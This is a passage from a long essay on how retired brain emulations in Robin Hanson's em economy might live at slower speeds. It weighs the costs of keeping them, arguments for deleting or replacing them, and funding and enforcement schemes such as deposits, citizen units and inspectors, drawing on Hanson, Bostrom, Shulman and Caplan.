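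### Friends, work and ghosts

Slowing also separates Alice from most of the people she knows. A friend who still works at speed 1,000 has to wait 17 hours of his own time for her to finish a one-minute answer. If he too retires in a calendar month, he will then have time for her, but he will have lived 83 years since they last talked properly.

Alice would lose less if her friends slowed down with her. Hanson expects that in the biggest labour markets, employers will copy ems in whole teams, whose members socialise mostly with one another and end or retire together. If the owner slows her whole team to the same speed, she keeps the people she sees every day.

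Going back to work would be hard for Alice. If the em economy doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in each year of her retirement. Hanson expects the jobs of ems slower than speed 1,000 to change before their careers end. At human speed, a skill might well be out of date before Alice had finished learning it. Hanson also expects old minds to become worse at learning, and slowing down can delay that decline but not undo it.

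Alice would also lose social standing. According to Hanson, em speeds will cluster about a factor of eight apart, and the clusters will form social classes with the fastest at the top. Slowing from speed 1,000 to speed 1 would take her down about three classes. Working ems wouldn't see retirees in the default view of a shared space, though they could ask to. Hanson also thinks votes could feasibly be weighted by speed, which would leave her with a thousandth of her old vote.

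In a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, and says they seem more ghostly the slower they are. Ghosts in folklore have little influence on the physical world, rarely speak, stay in their old haunts and brood on old issues. Slow retirees similarly have less awareness, wealth and influence than working ems, take a long time to answer and are set in their ways. They may spend much of their time watching and judging working ems. Hanson writes that one can talk to them "with trouble", but that it is usually wise to ignore them, because they aren't much use as allies and sometimes hurt people who deal with them.

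This is a good description of how Alice would look to a busy programmer running at speed 1,000. We learn much less from it about her own life, because two retirees at the same speed find each other lively. Retirees would also have plenty of company, which ghosts avoid, since with month-long careers and monthly doubling there would be at least about as many retirees as workers. By Hanson's standard every biological human would seem a ghost too, and most of them seem to think their lives worth living. But Alice would lose influence, and that could hurt her when workers make decisions about retirees.

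### What human speed offers

An em can find company at any speed that enough others choose. Billions of biological people already live at human speed and can't choose another. Hanson told MIT IDE that humans would quickly have to retire but would be rich as a group, and would have the Earth outside the em cities to themselves, at least for a while. An em who retired to human speed could therefore join a large and prosperous society.

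Alice could also join it in person. Hanson expects that the faster an em runs, the smaller the body it can control naturally, down to about a millimetre tall at 1,000 times human speed. An em at human speed would suit a human-sized body, so she could sit at her sister's kitchen table. By the same rule, a mind at a hundredth of human speed would suit a body well over a hundred metres tall.

Slower minds can meet in virtual reality over longer distances. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet without a noticeable delay. At human speed the range is about 15,000 kilometres, because a mind a thousand times slower can tolerate a delay a thousand times longer. Alice could therefore live on hardware somewhere cheap and remote and still meet people across most of the Earth.

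At human speed, Alice can also follow elections, lawsuits and childhoods as they unfold. If her sister has 30 years left to live, Alice can have 30 years of her company. At a hundredth of that speed, Alice would experience those years as less than four months, and her sister would finish a sentence before Alice could make out a word.

A group of retirees could agree to run at a hundredth of human speed and keep one another company. But this would be a poor bargain, because the world's laws, prices and owners would change a hundred times faster for them than for humans, and each would save at most $3.61 a year at the prices assumed for Alice. Slowing down would be a better bargain if each mind needed its own fast processors and memory at the unfavourable prices, since human speed would then cost $72 an hour, or if there were too many retirees for all of them to run at human speed.

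### When a mind might prefer something else

A short, fast life may be the better choice if the society is likely to fail soon. Suppose Alice has enough savings to pay for 2.5 years at human speed at today's prices. If computing prices halved every two years and her savings earned 5 percent a year, she could live at human speed indefinitely. She could instead spend everything on 22 hours at 1,000 times human speed and live 2.5 subjective years. That is more than the two years she would get at human speed if the society lasted only two more years, but far less than she would get if it lasted a thousand.

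If the danger is the same every year, slow running gives more life on average when the society's expected remaining life is longer than the endowment, counted in years of human-speed upkeep. If Alice's savings double every month along with the em economy, the endowment is only 44 days of upkeep, so slow running gives more life even in an era as short as Hanson's. Measuring pleasure by clock time favours slow running even more, because 22 hours of fast running would contain only 22 hours of pleasure.

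She might also choose the fast life to stay with her friends. A mind that cares mostly about its work and its friends, who also run fast, could reasonably prefer 2.5 more years with them to a century among strangers.

Pausing makes sense for a mind waiting for something likely to happen, such as cheaper hardware or a partner's retirement. If Alice's partner has a week left to work, she can pause for the week and lose none of her subjective life, though he will be 19 years older when she wakes. Pausing doesn't protect her from a collapse, which would destroy a stored mind as surely as a running one. If she knew that the society would end in exactly two years, her best plan would be to pause until the last two days. By then her savings would buy more than twice as much computing, enough for about five and a half subjective years at speed 1,000. If she doesn't know the date, waiting longer makes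 her more likely to lose everything she has saved.

Running well below human speed suits someone who is more curious about how history unfolds than attached to people living at normal speed. At a hundredth of human speed, she could watch a thousand years pass in what felt to her like ten.

Some minds might prefer deletion. A copy made an hour ago might rather leave its money to its sibling than spend a century as a retired near-duplicate. Another mind might be in pain that nobody can treat, or might have had enough after several hundred subjective years. A pause would also stop the pain and leave some hope of a cure, but a mind might refuse one for fear of what a thief could do with its stored state. Hanson thinks ems will usually have a right to suicide. Alice could start at human speed and switch to any other option later, as long as she keeps enough money for it.

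## Whether the hardware should go to other minds instead

At human speed, Alice uses only a thousandth of the hardware she used when she worked. But that thousandth could run somebody else, who might enjoy it just as much.

Hardware that runs one mind at speed 1,000 can run a thousand minds at human speed, if they take turns in fast memory. Either way, the minds live a total of a thousand subjective years in each outside year. Kent compares running many lives at once with running them one after another, and finds it hard to justify preferring either, provided that all the lives get finished. So somebody who judges outcomes by adding up welfare over subjective time would give Alice no priority for having been there first, and wouldn't mind whether a year of processing went to her, to a new mind that enjoys life as much, or to a worker who is already running.

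A worker's earnings break the tie. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, explains that ems would earn and expand their hardware through productive work. A worker on Alice's thousandth of the hardware would help to pay for more processors and more minds, whereas Alice writes letters to her sister and cannot earn her upkeep. Someone who adds up welfare should therefore delete Alice and give her hardware to the worker, as long as the worker's life is good and the deletion distresses nobody else. A writer at Econlib (2009) understood Hanson to care about aggregate rather than per-capita welfare.

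The argument depends on measuring pleasure by subjective time. If we measured it by clock time, a thousand slow minds would have a thousand times as much pleasure as one fast mind, and the owner would have a reason to slow the workers down too.

### What a thousandth of a worker is worth

Where competition has pushed pay down to upkeep, a worker's output is worth about what her hardware rents for. Keeping Alice at human speed therefore costs the economy only about $3.65 a year, which a single worker could make up by working less than a minute and a half longer each subjective day.

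The loss grows if the owner would have invested the output. Suppose the owner puts everything that Alice's thousandth could earn into more hardware, and the total doubles every month along with the em economy. It could run about one worker after ten months and about 16,800 after two years. By then, those workers would have lived about two million subjective years in total, compared with Alice's two.

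The loss from one programmer's retirement looks enormous on its own but is tiny relative to the rest of the economy, which has grown by the same factor, nearly 17 million. If the economy had a billion workers when she retired, it is now one part in a trillion smaller than it would have been, which puts its growth about four microseconds behind. This is little comfort to someone who strictly adds up welfare, because two million years of life count the same whatever fraction of the total they are. But that person would have to object equally to anything else that people consume instead of investing. A worker who takes a subjective year off gives up as much as Alice does in a year of retirement, and so does a biological human who spends $3.65 on lunch.

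If every worker retires to human speed after a month, each month's retirements take up hardware equal to a thousandth of the workers', so the workers' hardware grows that much more slowly. After two years it is 2.4 percent smaller than in an economy that deletes its retired minds, or about a day behind. At the unfavourable memory prices, where a slowed mind costs a twenty-ninth as much as a worker, it is 56 percent smaller, or about five weeks behind.

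Retired minds may enjoy life more than workers do, which counts in their favour under the same accounting. But at the end of those two years, a retired year would have to be about 17 times as good as a working one to make up for the missing workers. When growth stops, nothing compounds, so a retired year only has to be better than a working one by the value of the lost work.

### What Alice could say in reply

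Alice could point out that she exists, while her replacement may not. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss "person-affecting" views, on which people have duties only to those who exist. They quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On such a view, nobody has to weigh Alice's year against a year for a mind that hasn't been made. The essay *For The People Who Are Still Alive* similarly suggests that people should care about what share of their own future selves are happy, and that having more of those selves is no great benefit. It leaves open whether a civilization has any duty to create lots of happy people.

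Hanson objected to this kind of partiality toward existing minds in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group page about Bostrom's book. He wrote that universal abundance requires strict limits on population growth, so it means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't yet. But a mind that nobody makes isn't poor, so his objection will persuade only people who already give moral weight to minds that might never exist.

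Shulman and Bostrom give a better reason for doubt, which is that a strict person-affecting view has implications few people accept. For example, it implies that nobody alive today has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder view gives existing minds some extra weight. If Alice's year counts double, she keeps her hardware unless a new mind would benefit more than twice as much from it.

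Even the strict view protects Alice less than it seems to. An owner can copy Bob first and then argue that he exists too. The owner could also give the hardware to a mind that was already running. Shulman and Bostrom observe that existing minds can gain subjective time by running faster. If Bob were already at work and the owner used Alice's thousandth to run him at speed 1,001, he would gain exactly the year that she loses.

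Ending a life also seems different from declining to start one. In a 2012 online discussion about uploads, a translator couldn't tell whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad. If somebody had proposed making another such person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why anyone would want to. But the translator wasn't ready to die, and had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to. It seems reasonable to set a higher bar for starting a life than for continuing one, and the replacement argument doesn't allow for that difference.

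This difference is a reason not to delete Alice, but the owner can give her hardware to Bob by pausing her instead. Pausing her doesn't kill her, at least while there is some prospect that she will wake. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories treat giving away one's own possessions as generous rather than required, and redistributing other people's as forbidden. Such theories protect Alice's claim to her thousandth if she has bought it, however many other minds would enjoy it more, but they protect her landlord's claim if she rents it.

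They also consider the possibility that death is bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts off. If so, rapid replacement would do more harm per year of life. A month-long career at speed 1,000 contains 83 subjective years and ends in one death. Some of the short-lived copies that Reason describes would end after a couple of subjective hours, so filling one subjective year would take about 4,400 copies and as many deaths. If each death were as bad as an hour of ordinary life is good, it would cancel half the value of a two-hour life, but only about a millionth of the value of the long career. So Alice has a better case against a stream of two-hour copies than against one long-lived Bob.

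Someone who gives priority to the worst off could also break the tie with Bob in Alice's favour. One more subjective year surely matters more to a mind that gets one per calendar year than to a mind that gets a thousand. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young when one could have lived long may be a large deprivation, or very unfair, and that this could give a digital mind an especially strong claim to resources.

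But the two-hour copies are the worst off, not Alice, who has lived 83 years since she was copied. Running all of them at human speed would take far more hardware than the workers have. Someone who always put the worst off first might divide Alice's thousandth among them. There will always be more of them as long as copying continues, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that such population growth would make claims for support "effectively insatiable".

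A promise would avoid these comparisons. In Hanson's 2008 version, a lender could guarantee slow retirement before the copy exists. If Alice agreed to copying on those terms, the lender owes her the hardware even if Bob would enjoy it more, just as a debtor has to repay a creditor even if he knows somebody poorer.

However, a promise covers only the minds that asked for one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that it will be possible to find people who consent to being copied with minimal or no assurances about the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies, and lenders would prefer them because they cost less. But the copy inherits the egoism, so once it is running, it cares about its own fate, which nobody has guaranteed.

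It also matters who the replacement is. One brain scan can fill any amount of hardware, so the cheapest new mind is usually another copy of somebody who already has millions. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good to create than one with a billion different people. He also sees a possible injustice in giving one person many lives and everybody else none. If he is right, deleting the last Alice to make room for a ten-millionth Bob makes the world worse. His view gives much less reason to keep a ten-millionth Alice, unless decades of separate life have made her different enough from the other copies.

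### Armstrong and Hanson on many short lives

So far the replacement's life has been assumed to be good. In July 2012 Armstrong questioned this on the forum LessWrong, in a post about "Malthusian copying", a future in which unhappy uploads who nevertheless love life die in huge numbers. Hanson replied in the comments that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had lives not worth living. He suspected that Armstrong wanted above all for people very much like himself to keep dominating the world. He added that any competitive future contains a lot of death if "death" is defined broadly, but that individuals needn't often feel terror about it, since that depends on framing and psychology.

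Armstrong answered that he would prefer those past lives to have been better, not more numerous. He wanted plenty of change, towards more excitement, freedom and fun. He would eagerly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of him, to avoid a future full of death, with little individual choice and possibly a lot of pain. Hanson acknowledged that they might simply disagree about trading the number and length of lives for quality.

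Another reader asked Hanson whether his em future was something to work towards or to avoid. Hanson said it depended on the alternative, and the reader suggested life as it is now. Hanson replied that ems wouldn't replace biological people. He said the world would gain "trillions of ems with lives worth living", who would live about as well as the humans alongside them, and that this sounded good to him.

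This comparison leaves out the alternatives that matter to Alice, such as an em economy that slows its retired minds, or one that makes fewer copies. It also assumes that the lives are worth living. Hanson predicted in 1994 that most uploads would come to value life "even when life is hard or short", because evolution would favour those who did. Such selection would favour minds that want to go on living whether or not they enjoy it, so an em's wish to live is some evidence of a good life, but weaker evidence than a human's.

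Slow retirement would answer much of Armstrong's objection about death and part of his objection about choice, since a retired mind could decide how to spend its time. It wouldn't change the minds' working lives, so if those are miserable, he would still have a reason to want fewer of them. When copies last two hours, retiring all of them at human speed isn't feasible, and he would presumably prefer that nobody made them.

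With month-long careers, Hanson would lose just 2.4 percent of his workers after two years, and the retired minds would also have lives worth living. But somebody who cares only about the total would still object, because 2.4 percent of a trillion workers is 24 billion lives, about three times the number of humans now alive.

### Minds that get more out of the same hardware

Alice's claim to the hardware would be weaker if the replacement enjoyed life far more than she does. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick called something similar a "utility monster". Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, and several would weaken Alice's claim.

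Designers could give a new mind longer and more intense pleasures, without the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, they could give the mind wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. They could also make the mind smaller. Much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet totally blind people seem just as aware as anyone else, so a mind without that part might have as good a life on less hardware.

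An upload is a model of a brain that evolved to reproduce, so it probably isn't the best way to turn processing into happiness. If a designed mind got a hundred times as much welfare from the same hardware, each year of Alice's life on it would take the place of a hundred equally good years. Slowing her further wouldn't change that ratio, because it would reduce her welfare in proportion to her hardware use. Even if her year counted double because she already exists, the hundred years would still outweigh it.

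The same efficiency argument would favour Alice over her own family. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They think this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources are scarce. Anyone who would take Alice's hardware for the sake of efficiency should therefore take her sister's food first. Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, humanity ought to hand over everything once super-beneficiaries exist, and perish if it is no longer useful.

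Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise by comparing three policies, which give all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For a utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human perspective it may be more than 90 percent as desirable as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy much richer. Someone unsure which view is right therefore gives up little by choosing the split.

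The 0.01 percent in Shulman and Bostrom's example is for humans, but it would be hard to reserve a share for Alice's sister and nothing for Alice. They test such arrangements against the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They grant that people may owe different duties to a mind very unlike a human one, but say that this doesn't apply to whole brain emulations.

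If careers last a month and the economy doubles monthly, slowed uploads need about 0.14 percent of the hardware to live at human speed. If they got 0.01 percent, they would run at about a fourteenth of human speed, or 25 subjective days a year. If copies retired after one subjective day, each would get a little over a minute a year. But if the group admitted no new members, the share it needed would halve every time the economy doubled, and after four months 0.01 percent would run them all at human speed.

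A limit on copying would therefore do more for Alice than a somewhat larger share. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such a limit needn't be unjust. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, they would probably accept legal limits on how fast they reproduced. Similar limits may therefore be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves as easily.

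The compromise is easier to accept before super-beneficiaries exist. Once they do, a utilitarian would want to give them the last 0.01 percent as well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most people already accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Slowed uploads would probably cost less per head than any of these.

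Alice could also become a little more like a super-beneficiary. Shulman and Bostrom note that uploaded humans might partly share some of the advantages of designed minds. If somebody could turn down her capacity for pain and boredom, she would get more out of her thousandth, and nobody would have to delete her. But they warn that radical changes to a human psyche could destroy personal identity, and an Alice who enjoyed life a hundred times as much might be a different person.

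## Who would pay, and what would stop others from deleting

At the prices assumed for Alice, her retirement at human speed costs about a cent a day. How this is funded affects how many copies employers make, and so how many retired minds will need support.

### Savings, deposits and the clan

Alice could save for her own retirement. Hanson expects almost all em wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which may leave some room for saving. An endowment of about $9 is only 3 percent of her upkeep over a month-long career. Relying on savings also discourages careless copying, because if Alice copied herself, the two would have to split the $9, leaving each with $4.50.

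But no mind has to save. One that doesn't can work for 3 percent less, and lenders will prefer it. How much a mind can save also depends on who owns the right to copy it. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog post *Ems Like Alters?* argued that if ems owned their own blueprints, they would receive the profit from a good one. Shulman had expected investors to take most of it.

A deposit makes the saving compulsory and requires whoever orders the copy to pay for it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for humans if having children ever became as easy as copying. Parents would have to post a bond covering each child's needs before creating it. For Alice, an employer would pay about $9 into a fund that belongs to the new copy. The employer then bears the full cost of the copy, including retirement, and orders one only if the work is worth that much. Unlike Hanson's loan guarantee, a deposit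 also protects copies whose originals never thought to ask for protection.

A $9 deposit would end the use of copies that last one subjective day. Such a copy costs a cent to run, so the deposit is more than 900 times the cost of the work. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies save employers a factor of two or three compared with longer-lived workers, so employers would stop using them once the deposit exceeded one or two times the cost of the work. A one-cent deposit might be low enough, and if it were invested and doubled every month along with the em economy, it would pay for about eight days of life a year. A legislature would have to choose between letting these copies retire at a fraction of human speed and giving up the savings they bring employers.

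If the money goes back to Alice's employer when she dies without using it, the employer has a reason to want her dead. It would be safer to pass the money to other retired minds.

A clan, Hanson's term for all the copies of one original, could instead pay the bill. He expects clans to act as units of finance and legal liability anyway. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* asked whether each lineage could copy itself as much as it liked and be responsible for sustaining every copy. Another replied that this is usually the default in a simple market economy.

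A clan that has to support its retired members will think harder before it makes new members. But it is a poor insurer, because its members tend to lose their jobs at the same time. If each working Alice can spare 3 percent of her upkeep, she can support 30 retired ones, so a clan of a million needs about 32,000 members still working. When a new language makes all the Alices obsolete, no one is left working to support them. Clans in different trades could insure one another, or a clan could train its members in several trades, as Hanson suggested in 2008 for other reasons.

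### A public minimum

If a government promised every uploaded mind enough to live at human speed, with no conditions, it would subsidize copying. An employer who ran a copy for one day would spend a cent on the work and leave the public to pay $9 for the copy's retirement, so each dollar of wages would create about $900 of public debt. Someone who just wanted more copies of herself wouldn't need to find them work. If the government set aside $3.65 billion a year, enough for a billion minds, one person could use it all up in a month by doubling her numbers every day.

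Bostrom (2004) concluded in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a guaranteed minimum income for uploads that could reproduce without limit would very quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Even settling space in every direction at the speed of light wouldn't help for long, because the number of copies would grow exponentially while the resources within reach would grow only with the square of time.

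Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans and digital minds get equal payments from such a fund, the payment falls below what a human needs and toward what a digital mind needs. They add that if the government instead tries to get the most benefit from each dollar, nearly all the money goes to digital minds, because the amount that supports a human for a day can support a digital mind for a year.

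A deposit removes most of this incentive. Once the maker has paid for a copy's retirement in advance, the public minimum has to cover only the shortfall if the deposit is too small, for example because memory prices rise fivefold. Makers would still gain by arguing for low deposits, so someone else should set them.

### Citizen units

Another participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggested in 2015 that the law should give rights to "citizen units" instead of individuals. A unit would be one person and all their copies, however many there are. Each unit would get a fixed number of votes, a basic income that might be a constant fraction of the economy, and the freedom to run its own affairs. Making another copy would bring no extra income or votes, so the unit would have to support the copy from its own budget, as a family supports a child.

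Copies who have changed a lot might want to leave and form their own unit. The proposal limits how many can do so each year, based on how fast the economy is growing. Those who miss out can stay where they are, or wait either running extremely slowly or switched off and compressed. Suppose there are 30 places and 300 new applicants each year. After ten years, 2,700 applicants are waiting, and a new one faces a 90-year wait. At a hundredth of human speed, that would feel like less than 11 months. Slowing works well here because a place will eventually open for each applicant.

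The proposal does much less for a copy whose own unit wants to delete her. Its author accepted that units would sometimes make bad decisions and have to kill members, but hoped they could merge a copy's memories into a sibling instead. A critic objected that if a unit may kill its members without penalty, it can surely abuse them too. The author suggested something like child protective services, with foster units for abused copies, but the critic asked whether threatening a member with death would count as abuse. Also, if the law lets a suffering copy appeal, nobody who is about to split can arrange for one copy to suffer so that the other can benefit.

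One defence of letting a unit run itself was that a copy who complains that her near-identical sibling oppresses her is admitting she would have done the same in her sibling's place. This may be fair an hour after the split, but it is a bad argument after 83 subjective years apart. Even an hour after the split, it would justify mistreating anyone who might have behaved badly given the chance.

The critic also asked what would stop hard-working units from using force, hacking, propaganda or politics to take resources from easygoing ones. The author assumed that a single power would enforce the law between units. The critic replied that any system is feasible under that assumption.

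### Whether groups that delete would win

Hanson expects competition to decide the matter. In *Ems Like Alters?* he argues that people already accept the killing of minds that are easy to make, citing the treatment of people with multiple personalities. Each personality, or "alter", has its own beliefs, values and memories, and seems to meet almost every proposed test for deserving moral respect. Yet he writes that clinicians normally try to get rid of alters as quickly as possible, and that the public knows and accepts this.

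Hanson's explanation is economic. People mourn teenagers the most because a teenager's death wastes the most past investment and future gain. Few people mourn alters because they are easy to create, at least in the right sort of body, and usually make that body less productive. Hanson expects ems to think of the copies in a clan in much the same way. In his view, the attitudes that make clans productive will spread, and these could include a "cavalier attitude toward ending em lives when convenient".

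But people may accept the treatment because they doubt that alters are separate persons, not because alters are cheap. If the treatment merges alters into one person, it also keeps memories that deletion would destroy. Nobody can slow an alter down to save money. An alter that got a thousandth of its body's time would live 86 seconds a day, while Alice gets a full day from a thousandth of the hardware she used at work.

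A group also gains very little by deleting retired minds when careers are long. A city whose workers retire to human speed after a month would take about 58 years to fall to half the size of a rival that deletes its retirees, much longer than the year or two Hanson estimates for the em era. At the unfavourable memory prices, the same decline would take only about 20 months, so competition could matter within the era.

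A guarantee of retirement might pay for itself. Workers who don't fear deletion have less reason to revolt, hide their knowledge from their replacements, or refuse to train for a narrow job that may disappear. Hanson thinks ems will work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. If retirement costs 0.14 percent of working upkeep, the employer breaks even if the guarantee yields one extra minute of work per day. If it costs 3 percent, the employer needs about 22 extra minutes.

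Employers could have equally calm workers without paying for the guarantee by hiring minds that aren't troubled by being deleted. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a copy made for a short task as something they chose not to remember, rather than as death. That attitude is easier for a copy made this morning than for a worker with 83 years of memories that nobody else has. So the guarantee is probably worth most to employers whose workers have long careers, and it also costs least there.

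Bostrom says a group can be outcompeted in two ways: it can lose its resources to rivals until it dies out, or it can keep everything it has while becoming a smaller part of the world. He is writing about minds that still enjoy things like humour, friendship and art, but the distinction also applies to a city that keeps its retirees. If the city only falls behind, its retirees go on living. Bostrom thinks a shrinking share would still be a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have gone to something better, and he doubts that the smaller group could protect its resources from theft forever.

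A participant in *Superintelligence 18* was more optimistic about morality. They argued that the first society to upload people will be the richest in history, and that richer societies have taken the right to a decent life more seriously. Eugenics could probably bring some of the benefits that people would want from emulations, but we find it more repugnant as we become richer. The participant also thought people might come to feel an important difference between "he's dead" and "he's not running", a moral change that would favour pausing.

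One participant replied that what we will choose together differs from what each of us would choose if we ruled the world, even if most of us share the same principles. Another participant imagined that all minds make one copy a year, but 1 percent also make an extra copy every ten years. If nobody dies, that 1 percent become the majority after about 94 years. The average mind then becomes poorer, and the argument from wealth no longer holds.

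Even poor societies can afford some rights. A worker whose upkeep is $3,650 a year isn't rich, but she can afford $3.65 to keep a retired colleague alive. The main difficulty is getting everyone to pay.

### What enforcement would need

A single country could try to protect retired minds on its own. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wage laws could force em wages up, and a law requiring deposits would also raise the cost of labour. Bostrom explains why such a law might not last. A country can control selection among its own residents, but if doing so makes it less productive, selection then acts between countries. Less generous countries grow faster, and generous ones shrink or repeal their laws, which they may do early because they expect this outcome. He concludes that only a singleton, a world power with no rival, could steer evolution in the long run.

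He uses "singleton" broadly. It could be a world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that most minds share and that includes a way to enforce itself. It needn't run everyone's life. He prefers taxes and subsidies to outright bans, since bans would forbid many useful things. Taxing copies without deposits and spending the money on retired minds would follow the same approach. He also explains why charity probably wouldn't be enough. A million people may all want retired minds to survive, but each knows that her own gift hardly matters, so each spends the money on something else.

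Bostrom's argument is strongest for policies that cost a lot. He warns that when minds can copy themselves quickly, long-run effects may arrive soon. But a city that loses half its relative size in 58 years has time to negotiate with its rivals, and a treaty among the largest em cities might be enough. If growth stops, the argument gets stronger again, because retired minds accumulate until they use as much hardware as the workers.

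Any such law also needs inspectors, since deleting a mind leaves no body. Hanson notes that regulating copying would take strong surveillance, which he thinks is hard to manage. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that society will have to monitor even privately owned computers if they can house minds. Otherwise, an owner could create, imprison or murder somebody inside one without anyone noticing. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector with full access that reports any crimes and then discards its memory of the visit. Anyone could read the inspector's source code to check how it works.

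At Alice's prices, running an inspector for a subjective hour costs about a twenty-fifth of a cent, so money is hardly an obstacle. But the authorities would have to treat inspectors with some care too. If they used a fresh copy for each visit and deleted it afterward, each inspection would kill a mind. They could instead return the inspector to its state from an hour earlier, so that it lost only that hour.

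Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", artificial minds built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two cities that distrust each other could build one together, or the less skilled city could design it and the more skilled one inspect it. A treaty bot could protect retired minds for a very long time, but it could also protect a tyrant. Bostrom concedes that a singleton, a single authority able to make decisions for the whole world, would raise the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

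### Whether slow investors would be robbed

A worker at speed 1,000 has almost three years to plan during one day of Alice's retirement, and 11 months while she sleeps for eight hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Alice's situation is equivalent to being awake for one minute a day.

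Biological humans would be in the same position, and Hanson hopes they will become the em world's retirees. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) calls Hanson's case for this much weaker than it looks. Hanson has compared slow investors to today's pensioners. Younger people could vote to take pensioners' savings but don't, partly because the people in the group "everybody who isn't retired" have little else in common. Similarly, right-handed people could rob left-handed people but don't. Wealthy ems and fund managers would also have reasons to oppose confiscation. Alice is better protected than a biological human in one respect, because every worker may expect to be in her position one day.

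History gives some support to both sides. Benjamin Franklin left money in 1790 that paid out two centuries later, as he had planned. But Russian insurance policies were worth little after 1917, and very few medieval charitable foundations still exist. Workers running at speed 1,000 live through two centuries in 73 days. If they have one revolution per century of their own time, Alice has to survive ten in each year of her retirement. With a 10 percent chance of losing everything in each revolution, she has about a 35 percent chance of getting through the year. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans will need extremely stable peace and property rights if upheavals start to happen at digital speed.

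Fast growth also makes slow investors stand out. In an economy that doubles every month, a $20,000 investment grows to about $82 million in a year, while wages stay near subsistence. Poor workers may see little reason to respect a fortune that someone made without working.

The best answer to the risk of seizure is that the slow minds' fortune may be enormous for one worker but tiny for the whole society. If they own one part in a quadrillion, voters wouldn't notice any improvement from seizing it. Retired ems on 0.14 percent of the workers' hardware are a larger target, but taking all of it would raise each worker's living standard by just 0.14 percent. Few people would start a revolution for that, especially if it put their own retirement at risk.

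This protects Alice against voters but not against thieves. A thief doesn't have to share the proceeds with the whole society, so the operator of her data centre might find her savings well worth taking. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror who massacres humans destroys their country's production, while one who hacks a population of digital minds can replace them and keep the hardware. The retired minds' share may also not stay small. If growth stops and they come to use as much hardware as the workers, robbing them would double what each worker has.

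Alice could get some protection by speeding up briefly. Suppose the law barred anyone from selling her hardware, changing her contract or pausing her until she had had a subjective day to respond. Her landlord would move her to a fast machine, where she would spend 86 seconds of outside time reading the papers and calling a lawyer before slowing down again. The processing would cost about a cent. A fast copy could also keep watch full-time for a thousand retired minds, but this would double what each of them pays, and they would have to trust the copy.

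### Ownership and rights

All of these arrangements assume that Alice can own savings or hold somebody to a promise. Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves". He argues that people feel little sympathy for beings they don't see as human, so the law probably won't protect ems. At first, humans will decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in, and they can choose docile people. Employers usually need to treat skilled workers well because they can't tell how much a worker could do, but an owner of ems can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten all the others with horrible pain if they do less. Caplan sees little reason for this control to weaken later. The prospect doesn't alarm him, because he thinks ems wouldn't be conscious.

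A reader, Peter McCluskey, questioned whether humans could supervise em slaves. An owner who checks on ordinary em workers once a day leaves them alone for about three of their years. A firm that waited for human decisions would probably lose to one whose em managers were free to act, and those managers would have reasons to treat their em employees with empathy. Hanson adds that when free workers earn little more than their upkeep, owning a slave brings little profit. That may make slavery less common, but it gives an owner no reason to keep a slave who has stopped working.

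Bostrom and Shulman think the original developer of a digital mind and whoever starts a particular copy both have a duty to consider its welfare, which fits well with making that person pay the deposit. They would also forbid using a mind for work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing institutions for the rights of digital beings now, because they expect events to move too fast for the usual trial and error. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes parts of Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too human, as if they were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world it doesn't fit. The fit is probably worst for copying. A right to life works well when everyone agrees how many people there are, but a million copies of Alice could count as a million people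 or something closer to one.

### Agreeing to be deleted

Suppose Alice agrees in the morning that a copy of her will do one job and then be deleted. The copy remembers agreeing, and Hanson thinks uploaded minds who can veto being copied will feel more responsible for their own existence. Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that two recent copies can resemble each other more than a person resembles herself decades earlier. So it seems reasonable for the copy to inherit Alice's debts and her promise to do the work.

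Enforcing the promise to die is less reasonable. An ordinary adult can't sign a binding contract to be killed next Friday, even if she means it. Copying makes such a contract more doubtful, because after the split one Alice gets the benefit and the other has to die.

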